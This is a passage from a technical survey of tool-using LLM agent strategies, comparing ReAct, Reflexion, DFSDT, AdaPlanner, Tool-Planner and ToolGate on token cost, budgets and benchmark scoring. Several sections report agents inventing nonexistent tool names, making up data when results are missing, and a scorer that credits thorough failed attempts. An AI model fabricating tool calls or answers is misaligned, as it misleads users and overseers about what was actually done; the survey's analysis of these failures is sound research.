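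| DFSDT, one step back | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Counting only tool calls would hide most of these differences. ToolMaze's recovery cost would be zero for both DFSDT and a ReAct agent that switches immediately. The counts would also be the same if every agent chose converter C and emailed the wrong price.

### The worst case for depth-first search

The seven calls for DFSDT assume that the second converter works. In the worst case, the search explores the whole tree. If the agent can make b different calls at each node and the tree is d levels deep, the number of tool calls is

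T = b + b² + ... + b^d

and the number of model calls is 2T + 1, because the agent also has to give up once at every node, including the root. With three options at each of four levels, that makes 120 tool calls and 241 model calls. At ten levels it makes 177,145 model calls.

A budget on model calls also limits which branches a search can reach. In the four-level tree, each option for the first step uses up to 80 model calls, so a search with a budget of 50 that starts with a bad first step may use it all before trying another. Agents usually give up on a bad branch well before exhausting it, so real searches use far fewer calls than the maximum, but this isn't guaranteed.

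### Why tokens grow faster than calls

A language model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the program normally sends the whole conversation again with every call. If the instructions and tool definitions take P tokens and each step adds a tokens, the input for N calls is:

N × P + a × N(N − 1)/2

With P at 2,000 and a at 500, six calls use 19,500 input tokens and twelve use 57,000, so doubling the calls nearly triples the input tokens. Input can therefore account for most of the cost. In *Agent-UCT* (2026), which searches for good ways to organise an agent's work, input tokens made up 96.2% of the search cost after weighting for model size.

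Restarting is less wasteful in tokens than in calls because the second attempt starts with a short context. Under the same assumptions, Reflexion's ten calls in the hotel task use about 30,000 input tokens, while ten calls in one continuous ReAct run would use 42,500. DFSDT also saves tokens when it drops an abandoned branch.

The program can save tokens by shortening long tool results. Qin and colleagues removed unimportant fields from any API response over 1,024 tokens, then cut off whatever still exceeded that length. They found that this kept the important information. However, cutting off a result can create the kind of incomplete data that led agents to invent answers in Kaynar and colleagues' tests.

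#### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider reuses its work on the opening of a prompt if a recent prompt began with the same text, and usually charges much less for those tokens. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and storing them is free. The six-call run then costs as much as 6,000 ordinary input tokens and the twelve-call run as much as 12,450, so cost is again roughly proportional to the number of calls.

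The savings apply to a large share of real traffic. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet read more than half of its input from the cache. It averaged 18,200 tokens read from the cache, 4,900 written to it, 10,700 fresh input tokens and only 720 output tokens.

Caching suits ReAct best because its context only grows at the end. DFSDT can reuse the cached path down to the node it returns to. If a Reflexion lesson is added near the start of the prompt, the provider has to process everything after it again. Any fix that rewrites an earlier message, such as deleting a failed call or adding a note to the user's original request, has the same effect. Cached text also expires, so a long pause before a retry can lose the discount.

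Studies treat cached tokens differently, which makes their cost figures hard to compare. *Lost in the Maze* (2025), a study of agents that search the web, counts output tokens, uncached input tokens and tool fees, and so treats cached input as free. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), a paper on tree search, assumes that price rises in proportion to all input and output tokens. This is reasonable without caching, but would overstate the cost of a long run that uses caching.

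### What depth-first search cost in 2024

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, measured the overhead of search directly. They ran ReAct and DFSDT on 200 tasks from each of two ToolBench I1 test sets, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model of the time. Each pair of figures in the table lists ReAct first and DFSDT second. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

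| Model and test set | Success | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task | Tokens per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, I1-instruction | 54.0% → 69.5% | 15,032 → 37,328 | 27,800 → 53,700 | 144,000 |
| GPT-3.5, I1-tool | 55.0% → 67.5% | 16,270 → 45,443 | 29,600 → 67,300 | 233,000 |
| DeepSeek, I1-instruction | 40.0% → 55.0% | 17,815 → 47,382 | 44,500 → 86,100 | 197,000 |
| DeepSeek, I1-tool | 41.0% → 54.0% | 17,211 → 49,095 | 42,000 → 90,900 | 245,000 |

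The last column matters most for a developer choosing between the two methods. In the first row, DFSDT used 22,296 more tokens per task than ReAct and solved 15.5 more tasks in every hundred, so each extra success took about 144,000 tokens, five times what ReAct used per solved task. That may still be worthwhile if a person has to do the work when a task fails.

The paper reports an average "30.76% point improvement", but the gains in its figures average 14.0 percentage points. The sentence probably refers to the relative gain, which averages about 30%.

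Some of DFSDT's gain may come from making more model calls. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with repeated ReAct runs at equal cost. Qin and colleagues did, and the extra attempts accounted for about a third of the improvement. Repeated runs also helped in Huang and colleagues' tests. Mixtral-8x7B solved 57 tasks on its first run and 20 more in two further runs, although the model's score in the paper's main results is only 12%, or 24 tasks.

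The definition of success is another limitation. A task counted as solved if the agent used every tool that three human experts marked as required. This criterion doesn't check the final answer, and it apparently gives no credit for a substitute the experts left out. The scores therefore measure how well the agent finds the expected tools more than how well it recovers when one of them is down.

#### Invented tool names

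Searching made DeepSeek much more likely to call tools that don't exist. Its rate of invented names rose from 0.56% to 16.87% on I1-instruction and from 0.63% to 19.15% on I1-tool. GPT-3.5's rate on I1-instruction rose only from 1.48% to 1.65%. One possible reason for DeepSeek's increase is that DFSDT keeps prompting the agent for a call it hasn't tried. These tasks offered only about five APIs each, and a weaker model that has run out of real options may make one up. Part of the search budget is then used on calls that can't succeed.

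#### The step limit

Huang and colleagues also varied the maximum number of steps for ReAct. They count a thought, an action or an observation as a step, so six steps allow only about two tool calls. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model and test set | 6 steps | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, I1-instruction | 32.5 | 46.5 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-3.5, I1-tool | 32.5 | 41.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 |
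| DeepSeek, I1-instruction | 5.5 | 24.5 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek, I1-tool | 4.0 | 23.0 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 |

Setting the step limit too low lowers scores far more than setting it slightly too high. Most of the gain came within the first ten steps, and few of the later changes were statistically significant. The ReAct scores in the comparison with DFSDT match the 12-step results, although the paper's stated default is ten. DFSDT's lead with GPT-3.5 on I1-instruction would be 20 points instead of 15.5 if the comparison used ReAct's 10-step score.

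#### Other settings

Some changes that take less compute than search affected success as much. Shuffling the order of the tool list lowered DeepSeek's success on I1-tool from 41% to 27%, about as many points as DFSDT added. Adding useless tools from the same category lowered it to 32.5%. Agents with more tools tended to keep picking useless ones instead of stopping. A more detailed prompt raised Llama-3-70B's success from 8% to 30%. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes its choices more varied, added six points. Rewording the user's request made less difference. Developers should probably try changing the prompt and the tool list before adding search.

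### Tool-Planner's timings

Liu and colleagues measured time instead of tokens. DFSDT took 6 to 8 times as long as ReAct and AdaPlanner. Tool-Planner took about twice as long as those two methods and was more successful than DFSDT.

They attribute the difference to DFSDT's repeated replanning after errors, which can waste the results it has already collected. They give no call counts, but their published algorithm may explain why even a smooth run takes twice as long as ReAct. It makes one model call to plan, then two for each successful step, one to fill in the parameters and one to process the result. For n steps, that is 2n + 1 calls, compared with n + 1 for ReAct. Each failed tool adds one more, so the hotel task would take ten.

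DFSDT's slowdown is much larger than the 2.5- to 2.9-fold rise in tokens that Huang and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and test sets, and running time also includes waiting for live APIs, some of which may have timed out.

### More recent measurements

Restarting can look cheap in averages. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports mean tokens and cost over 50 episodes for each method and model:

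| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, tokens | 19,700 | 40,200 | 15,500 | 27,000 |
| Reflexion, tokens | 22,000 | 38,900 | 17,400 | 36,400 |
| ReAct, US cents | 0.33 | 11.06 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Reflexion, US cents | 0.37 | 10.68 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Reflexion cost between 3% less and 33% more than ReAct. This is consistent with the formula because the average includes episodes that needed no second attempt. The choice of model affected cost far more. ReAct cost over 30 times as much with GPT-4o as with GPT-4o mini.

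Newer models differ widely in price too. A run in *RelAgent* cost about $1.57 with GPT-5.2 and $0.11 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those figures come from counting the tokens in the conversation record, so they probably leave out the cost of resending the same text.

The time and tokens a tree-shaped method uses seem to depend mainly on how many steps it takes. *ReAcTree* (2025) divides a long task among a tree of agents. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its success rate was 25 percentage points higher than ReAct's, but it took more steps and more time. The two methods used a similar number of tokens per step. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ReAcTree performed about as well as ReAct did with the larger model and ran much faster.

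None of these figures isolates the number of model calls needed to recover from a broken tool, and none comes from the strongest models of late 2026. The formulas are a better guide to that number than the averages, if their assumptions about the agent's behavior hold.

### Setting limits

#### Retries

A retry saves model calls only if the alternative is more expensive. Let G be the number of calls needed to finish if the retry works, including the retry itself, and F the number needed if the agent goes straight to its alternative. Retrying first is cheaper on average if its chance of success is greater than

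1 / (F − G + 1)

After converter A's first error, a successful retry would finish the hotel task in three model calls. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Strategy | Calls to finish without a retry | Chance of success a retry needs |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3 | Never saves calls |
| DFSDT | 4 | Over 1/2 |
| Reflexion, rule as evaluator | 7 | Over 1/5 |

Under the made-up odds used earlier for a 503 error, the first retry has a 1/4 chance of working and the second a 1/6 chance. A Reflexion agent should therefore retry once before ending the attempt, while ReAct and DFSDT agents should move on without retrying. AdaPlanner can put the retry in the plan's code, where it needs no model call unless ask_LLM() has to read the result.

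The program should count retries per tool over the whole task. Otherwise the limits multiply. If the program calls a tool three times for every request and the agent requests converter A three times, the program calls A nine times.

#### Restarts

Reflexion also needs a limit on attempts. In the HotpotQA tests, Shinn and colleagues stopped after three failed attempts in a row. The right limit depends on the model. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with up to five rounds of reflection. The stronger reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, came close to their best scores after one or two rounds, while ordinary models often needed four or five.

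More rounds don't help with some failures. On a test of choosing a tool and filling in its parameters, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.22% both with and without reflection, partly because it made up data when it had no real results. A third attempt is hard to justify if the first two fail with the same error.

#### Depth and branching

The depth limit has to leave room for the longest route that could solve the task, including any detour. A developer can measure how many steps successful runs take without faults, then add a few. The average is too low a starting point because about half the tasks may need more steps.

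Limiting the options at each node saves more than slightly reducing the depth. In a four-level tree, cutting the options from three to two lowers the worst case from 241 model calls to 61. The limit can also vary by step. The hotel agent may need a choice of three converters, but it should have only one chance to send the email.

#### Total spending

A cap on tokens or money is safer than a cap on calls, since later calls are usually larger. The cap should cover every attempt and branch, along with the evaluator, the reflections and any tool fees. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) sets one budget for an entire search, but counts only output tokens. That may be adequate for the reasoning problems it studies, but it would miss most of the cost of an agent that repeatedly sends long tool results as input.

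A practical starting point is to set the limit at a multiple of the model calls a task normally takes. The hotel task takes five calls with ReAct when nothing fails, so a limit of ten would cover any recovery in the table except Reflexion with a model as evaluator. It would not be enough for a Reflexion run with a second failure.

The program should also reserve enough of the budget to finish properly. Before the agent starts another branch, the program can check that the budget would still cover the remaining steps and a final answer. If not, the agent should stop and report what it has and hasn't done. An agent that runs out of budget just after sending the email can't tell the user that it went out, so the user may run the task again and send a second one.

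## Comparing the strategies on multi-tool tasks

When Liu and colleagues ran all four strategies on ToolBench, depth-first search passed the most tasks and ReAct the fewest. ReAct did much worse than the others, but the order of the other three is uncertain because two of the baselines differ a lot from the published methods, and ToolBench's scoring rules can give an agent credit for a task it tried thoroughly but failed.

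### The four-way results

These are the average pass rates over ToolBench's six test sets, in percent:

| Strategy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 34.2 | 53.8 | 51.6 |
| Reflexion, adapted | 55.5 | 61.7 | 61.1 |
| AdaPlanner, adapted | 56.9 | 65.9 | 61.9 |
| DFSDT | 62.0 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Tool-Planner | 69.2 | 77.3 | 72.4 |

The strategies rank in the same order with all three models. DFSDT leads ReAct by 27.8 points with GPT-3.5 and by about 15 with the two stronger models.

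The averages hide some reversals. These are GPT-4's pass rates on each set:

| Strategy | I1 Instruction | I1 Tool | I1 Category | I2 Instruction | I2 Category | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.5 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 42.0 |
| Reflexion, adapted | 49.5 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| AdaPlanner, adapted | 52.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| DFSDT | 57.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 |

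(The set names describe how new the tasks and tools were to ToolLLaMA, so they say nothing about difficulty for GPT-4.)

Reflexion and AdaPlanner both beat DFSDT on the I1 Category set, but only with GPT-4. This may be due to chance, because DFSDT was only 4 points behind AdaPlanner, and a pass rate near 65% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.4 points. On the I2 Category set, all four strategies were within 2.5 points of each other.

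The choice of strategy mattered most on I3, where Reflexion's pass rate was 13 percentage points higher than ReAct's, and AdaPlanner's was 15 points higher than Reflexion's. DFSDT scored only one point higher than AdaPlanner, so the I3 results give little reason to prefer it.

Win rates differed much less. With GPT-4, the averages were 62.9% for ReAct, 66.4% for Reflexion, 67.7% for AdaPlanner and 68.4% for DFSDT. ReAct even had the highest win rate on the I2 Category set.

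#### APIBench

Liu and colleagues also tested the strategies on APIBench, which has 1,645 APIs for machine-learning models from TorchHub, HuggingFace and TensorFlow. The table shows average pass rates and, for GPT-4, the hallucination rate, all in percent.

| Strategy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | GPT-4, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.6 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 19.4 |
| Reflexion, adapted | 57.1 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 15.1 |
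| AdaPlanner, adapted | 58.5 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 14.6 |
| DFSDT | 67.5 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 11.5 |

DFSDT led more clearly on multi-tool tasks, scoring 7 to 9 points above the next-best strategy. Reflexion and AdaPlanner scored nearly the same, and both scored slightly below ReAct on the TensorFlow questions with GPT-4.

However, APIBench is a poor test of recovery from broken tools. In their comparison of datasets, Qin and colleagues list it as having no real API calls and no tasks that need several tools. An agent on APIBench mostly has to recover from its own mistakes, such as choosing an unsuitable API or inventing one.

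### What the comparison leaves out

**Adapted baselines.** The version of Reflexion in these tables never restarts the task. AdaPlanner is also simplified. Liu and colleagues describe it as similar to Reflexion, except that it explicitly corrects an error at a specific point by selecting the right tool. They don't mention code or assertions, which were central to the original method. The two baselines are therefore closely related, which may explain their similar scores. The tables compare fixing a failed step with backtracking, but provide little evidence about restarting a task or planning in code.

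The strategies had unequal budgets, as DFSDT took six to eight times as long as ReAct and AdaPlanner. In Qin and colleagues' equal-cost test, extra attempts explained about a third of DFSDT's gain over ReAct. If the same share applied here, they would account for about 5 points of its 14.7-point gain with GPT-4. The time difference matters even more in the comparison with AdaPlanner, which finished only 2.6 points behind DFSDT.

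Liu and colleagues proposed Tool-Planner, so they had more reason to tune it than the baselines. This problem is common in the field, and it casts more doubt on Tool-Planner's lead than on the order of the other four methods.

**Uncontrolled faults.** Liu and colleagues did not inject faults, so these scores, like others from ToolBench, combine recovery with ordinary skill at using tools.

### How ToolEval scores a run

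Liu and colleagues took their ToolBench measures from ToolEval, Qin and colleagues' scoring system. ChatGPT judges each run at least four times, and the majority verdict counts. It considers whether the task is solvable with the tools provided and how the run ended:

| End of the run | Solvable task | Unsolvable task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fully answers the request | Pass | Pass |
| The agent gives up after trying every API and learning nothing useful | Pass | Pass |
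| The agent gives up after trying only a few APIs | Fail | Pass |

Under the published rules, an invented answer to an unsolvable task fails. But Guo et al. and Du et al. both say the scoring passes every task the judge considers unsolvable.

#### Why the rules favour search

Suppose a user asks only for the value of 24,000 yen in euros, and all three converters are down. A ReAct agent calls converter A, gets an error and gives up. It fails because it tried only one of the three tools. A DFSDT agent also gives up after calling A, but the program then prompts it for a different call. It tries B and C, gives up again, and passes because it tried all three, although neither agent gives the user an answer.

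The second agent deserves some credit, since another converter might have worked. But giving it credit means the pass rate counts thorough but failed attempts along with completed tasks, and DFSDT's prompts push the agent towards such attempts.

The win rate has a similar bias. A passing run beats a failing one. If both runs pass or both fail, the judge applies six criteria, one of which favours the run that tried more potentially useful APIs. Suppose converter B works and two agents both answer 150 euros, but one called only B while the other called A first. The exploration criterion favours the second agent, even though its user waited longer for the same answer. The cost criterion penalises repeated calls only when both runs used the same number of APIs.

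Extra calls can be worthwhile, because an agent that calls both B and C can notice when their results disagree. Qin and colleagues found that some human experts preferred a quick solution with few APIs, while others preferred one that cross-checked its information.

#### Agreement with human judges

ToolEval's verdicts usually matched human judgements. Qin and colleagues found 87.1% agreement on passes and 80.3% agreement on wins across 300 tasks per method.

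Random errors by the judge would not create a lead for DFSDT. If the judge reversed 12.9% of verdicts at random, a true difference of D points would appear as

(1 − 2 × 0.129) × D ≈ 0.74 × D

so the scores would understate the difference. Errors that depend on the strategy are more serious, and the human check can't rule them out. All the runs in the pass-rate check used DFSDT, so it didn't measure how well the judge handled ReAct.

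Later checks were less favourable to ChatGPT as a judge. Du and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with people 73.9% of the time and GPT-4 96.5%. In Guo and colleagues' smaller samples, GPT-3.5 was right 68% of the time about whether an answer solved the task, and GPT-4 74%. On which of two solutions was better, GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, and GPT-4 78%.

#### The same tasks with different verdicts

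Guo and colleagues also found direct evidence that the errors depend on the strategy. In February 2024, they ran GPT-3.5 three times with each method on the 200 tasks of the I1 Instruction set. (They call the linear method "CoT", but it is evidently the one that Qin and colleagues call ReAct.) These are the averages of the three runs:

| | ReAct | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged unsolvable | 30.7 | 60.3 |
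| Answers judged to solve the task | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| Pass rate | 34.0% | 50.7% |

DFSDT solved about one more task in 200, yet its pass rate was 16.7 points higher. Most of that lead came from tasks that the judge called unsolvable. Both methods attempted the same tasks, so the judge should have found the same number unsolvable for each.

This was one model on one test set, at a time when many APIs no longer worked. But Liu and colleagues used the same scoring system, so their DFSDT scores may be inflated in the same way. Their Reflexion and AdaPlanner scores may also be inflated if those agents tried more tools than ReAct before giving up.

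### Results under stricter scoring

ToolBench's APIs changed or disappeared over time, which is called API drift. Guo and colleagues found that, by 2024, most of the calls they tested failed. Drift makes scores from different months hard to compare and the scoring rules more important, because a task whose tools have disappeared can count as a pass.

Du and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both responded by fixing the list of solvable tasks in advance. If N is the number of tasks judged unsolvable, S the number solved and U the number unsolved, Du and colleagues give the old and new pass rates as

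old = (N + S) / (N + S + U)

new = S / (S + U)

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks and the judge calls another 30 unsolvable. The old pass rate is 50%. If all 100 tasks are on the fixed list, the new rate is 20%, and the agent can't improve it by giving up.

Du and colleagues reviewed 1,100 tasks by hand and kept 632. They removed tasks with missing details or made-up web addresses. They also removed tasks that asked for a specific API, because it is hard to say whether an answer from a different API counts as a solution. Removing these is reasonable, but it means the test leaves out users who would not accept a substitute.

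For StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues had three language models vote on which tasks were solvable, which left 765. They also replaced the ChatGPT judge with GPT-4, as Du and colleagues did. The table shows average pass rates in percent.

| Scoring and model | ReAct | DFSDT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyTool's protocol, GPT-3.5 | 28.3 | 33.5 | 5.2 |
| AnyTool's protocol, GPT-4 | 29.6 | 38.9 | 9.3 |
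| StableToolBench, GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 46.6 | 63.0 | 16.4 |
| StableToolBench, GPT-4 (June 2023) | 48.2 | 58.5 | 10.3 |
| StableToolBench, GPT-4 Turbo | 53.1 | 60.6 | 7.5 |
| StableToolBench, ToolLLaMA | 33.9 | 46.6 | 12.7 |

DFSDT still leads in every row, so its advantage did not come only from the old rules. Its gains are smaller than the 24.6 points for ChatGPT and 13.9 for GPT-4 that Qin and colleagues reported, but the tasks, judge and state of the APIs had also changed.

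DFSDT's gains over ReAct call for caution. Under AnyTool's protocol, GPT-4's score on I3 rose from 2.6% with ReAct to 18.4% with DFSDT, but that is a rise from one task to seven out of 38. On StableToolBench, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was slightly lower with DFSDT (70.2%) than with ReAct (71.3%), so the extra passes did not come with better solutions overall.

These tests did not include Reflexion or AdaPlanner, so they can't confirm the order in Liu and colleagues' tables.

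### When fewer tools fail

If search helps mainly by recovering from failed calls, its advantage should shrink when the tools work. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, found roughly this. They trained a small language model on 95,272 request-response pairs to imitate real APIs, then used a version of it as the tool environment for StableToolBench. Averaged over the six test sets, the pass rates in percent were:

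| Model | ReAct | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 32.3 |

(These averages come from the scores on each set, because several of the printed averages don't match them.)

Despite the near-tie, results differed between the sets. With GPT-4o, DFSDT was 7.2 points ahead on the I1 Category set but 4.9 points behind on I3, where Liu and colleagues had found one of its largest advantages over ReAct.

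Guo and colleagues suggest that DFSDT's ability to try again mattered less because fewer APIs failed. Newer models could also need less help from search, but this can't be the whole explanation, because ToolLLaMA's gain from DFSDT fell from 12.7 points on the earlier StableToolBench to 0.4 here. But the judge and the simulator also changed between the two tests, and the researchers did not vary the failure rate on its own.

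They also introduced a second measure, in which a trained judge sees only the user's request and the final answer. GPT-4o scored 44.3% with ReAct and 45.3% with DFSDT. The judge gives no credit for effort, which avoids ToolEval's main bias. But it would probably accept converter C's 187.50 euros, because the answer looks complete and the judge never sees the tool results.

### ToolGate and newer models

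*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares ReAct, DFSDT, LATS, ToolChain and Tool-Planner on four recent models. It does not include Reflexion or AdaPlanner. It shares its first three authors with Tool-Planner, and both papers propose a new method.

ToolGate gives each tool a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. Before a call, it checks the precondition against a record of verified facts. After the call, it checks the result against the postcondition. If the result fails, ToolGate discards it and tries another suitable tool. In one example, a weather tool left out the humidity, so ToolGate rejected its report and used a different tool.

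The researchers used ToolBench and three types of task from MCP-Universe, which runs on real Model Context Protocol servers. All methods had the same execution limits. These are the success rates with GPT-5.2, in percent:

| Method | I1 | I2 | I3 | Navigation | Code repositories | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.5 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 18.87 | 24.24 | 65.0 |
| DFSDT | 70.0 | 75.3 | 63.8 | 19.98 | 27.27 | 67.5 |
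| Tool-Planner | 75.5 | 82.0 | 78.3 | 25.53 | 30.30 | 75.0 |
| LATS | 80.3 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 28.86 | 36.36 | 82.5 |
| ToolChain | 82.8 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 29.97 | 39.39 | 85.0 |
| ToolGate | 85.5 | 93.0 | 91.8 | 35.52 | 45.45 | 90.0 |

DFSDT's advantage over ReAct is modest. On I3, it ranged from 1.8 to 5.5 points across the four models, compared with 29 to 40 points in the Tool-Planner study. On MCP-Universe, DFSDT gained at most about one task in any domain. The repository domain, for example, has only 33 tasks, so one task is worth 3 points.

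LATS and ToolChain did much better than DFSDT. Both estimate which branch is most promising, while DFSDT follows the first call the model proposes. This suggests that how an agent searches matters more than whether it can backtrack. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because LATS with GPT-4.1-mini did not improve on ReAct in ML-Tool-Bench's long data-analysis tasks.

The ranking of ToolChain and Tool-Planner also reversed between the two papers. In the Tool-Planner study, ToolChain had a lower win rate than Tool-Planner on every ToolBench set, and Liu and colleagues argued that ToolChain works poorly with large tool collections. In the ToolGate study, ToolChain beat Tool-Planner in every comparison. The models and setup had changed, but the two studies had the same lead authors, and the reversal shows how much a baseline's score can depend on how researchers run it.

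#### Checking results instead of searching more

With GPT-5.2 on the MCP-Universe tasks, ToolGate's advantage over DFSDT came entirely from its checks on tool requests (preconditions) and results (postconditions). The full system averaged 57.0% and DFSDT averaged 38.3%, but ToolGate fell to 37.6% without either check. Checking results mattered more than checking requests, since ToolGate averaged 46.2% without postconditions and 52.5% without preconditions.

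Postconditions rejected 11.8% of tool calls. More than half of the rejected calls returned empty results, often when the tool had reported success. ReAct or DFSDT could easily treat such a result as progress.

In the hotel task, a postcondition would reject converter A's error, and the program would move on to another converter. Converter C's figure would pass unless the postcondition required a plausible exchange rate. The email is riskier because, as with Tool-Planner, a lost reply could lead the program to send the message twice.

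The ToolGate figures warrant some caution because the ToolBench scores again use ToolEval's measures. The paper's conclusion also describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate when models should refuse to use a tool, which the experiments did not test.

#### Other recent comparisons

ReAct beat Reflexion in ReliabilityBench, one of the 2026 studies described earlier, though on small samples. In another of those studies, it beat AdaPlanner on ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-9B. Neither study included depth-first search.

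### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison would give every strategy the same model, the same tools and the same information about substitute tools. It would also use each method as published. Reflexion would restart the task, without access to the correct answer, and AdaPlanner would write its plan in code. A further baseline would repeat ReAct until the budget ran out, to separate the effect of a strategy from that of extra attempts.

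**Faults.** The tester would inject both explicit and silent faults, each in transient and permanent forms. ToolMaze already does this, but its tests compared models and prompts, not these four strategies. As in ToolMaze, the fault should affect whichever suitable tool the agent calls first.

Each task also needs a version without faults. Suppose one strategy succeeds in 80% of tasks without faults and 60% with them, while another succeeds in 65% and 59%. The first is the better agent because it has the higher success rate in both conditions, but the second copes better with faults, keeping 91% of its fault-free success rate compared with 75% for the first.

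Each strategy would have the same limit on total tokens, including those used for plans, lessons, evaluations and abandoned branches. The tester should repeat the comparison at several limits, because search may need a high limit before it improves results.

A program would score each run by checking the final state of the world instead of asking a model whether the run looks successful. In the hotel task with converter B working, a run would pass only if the outbox contained exactly one email, with the figure of 150 euros. If every converter was down, a run would pass only if the outbox was empty and the agent had told the user what it could not do.

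**Sample size.** Detecting small differences between strategies requires many tasks. Suppose two strategies get different results on a fifth of the tasks. At the usual 5% significance level, a test would need about 630 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, and about 2,300 for a difference of 2.6 points, like the one between AdaPlanner and DFSDT with GPT-4. Comparing the strategies on each type of fault would require that many tasks for every type.

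MirrorAPI could supply part of the tool environment. Guo and colleagues did not test recovery from outages, but they note that a developer could add failures by hand or by changing the simulator's prompt. Tasks with lasting effects would also need a real mailbox or database, because the simulator generates each response from the current request and the tool's documentation and has no record of an email the agent has already sent.
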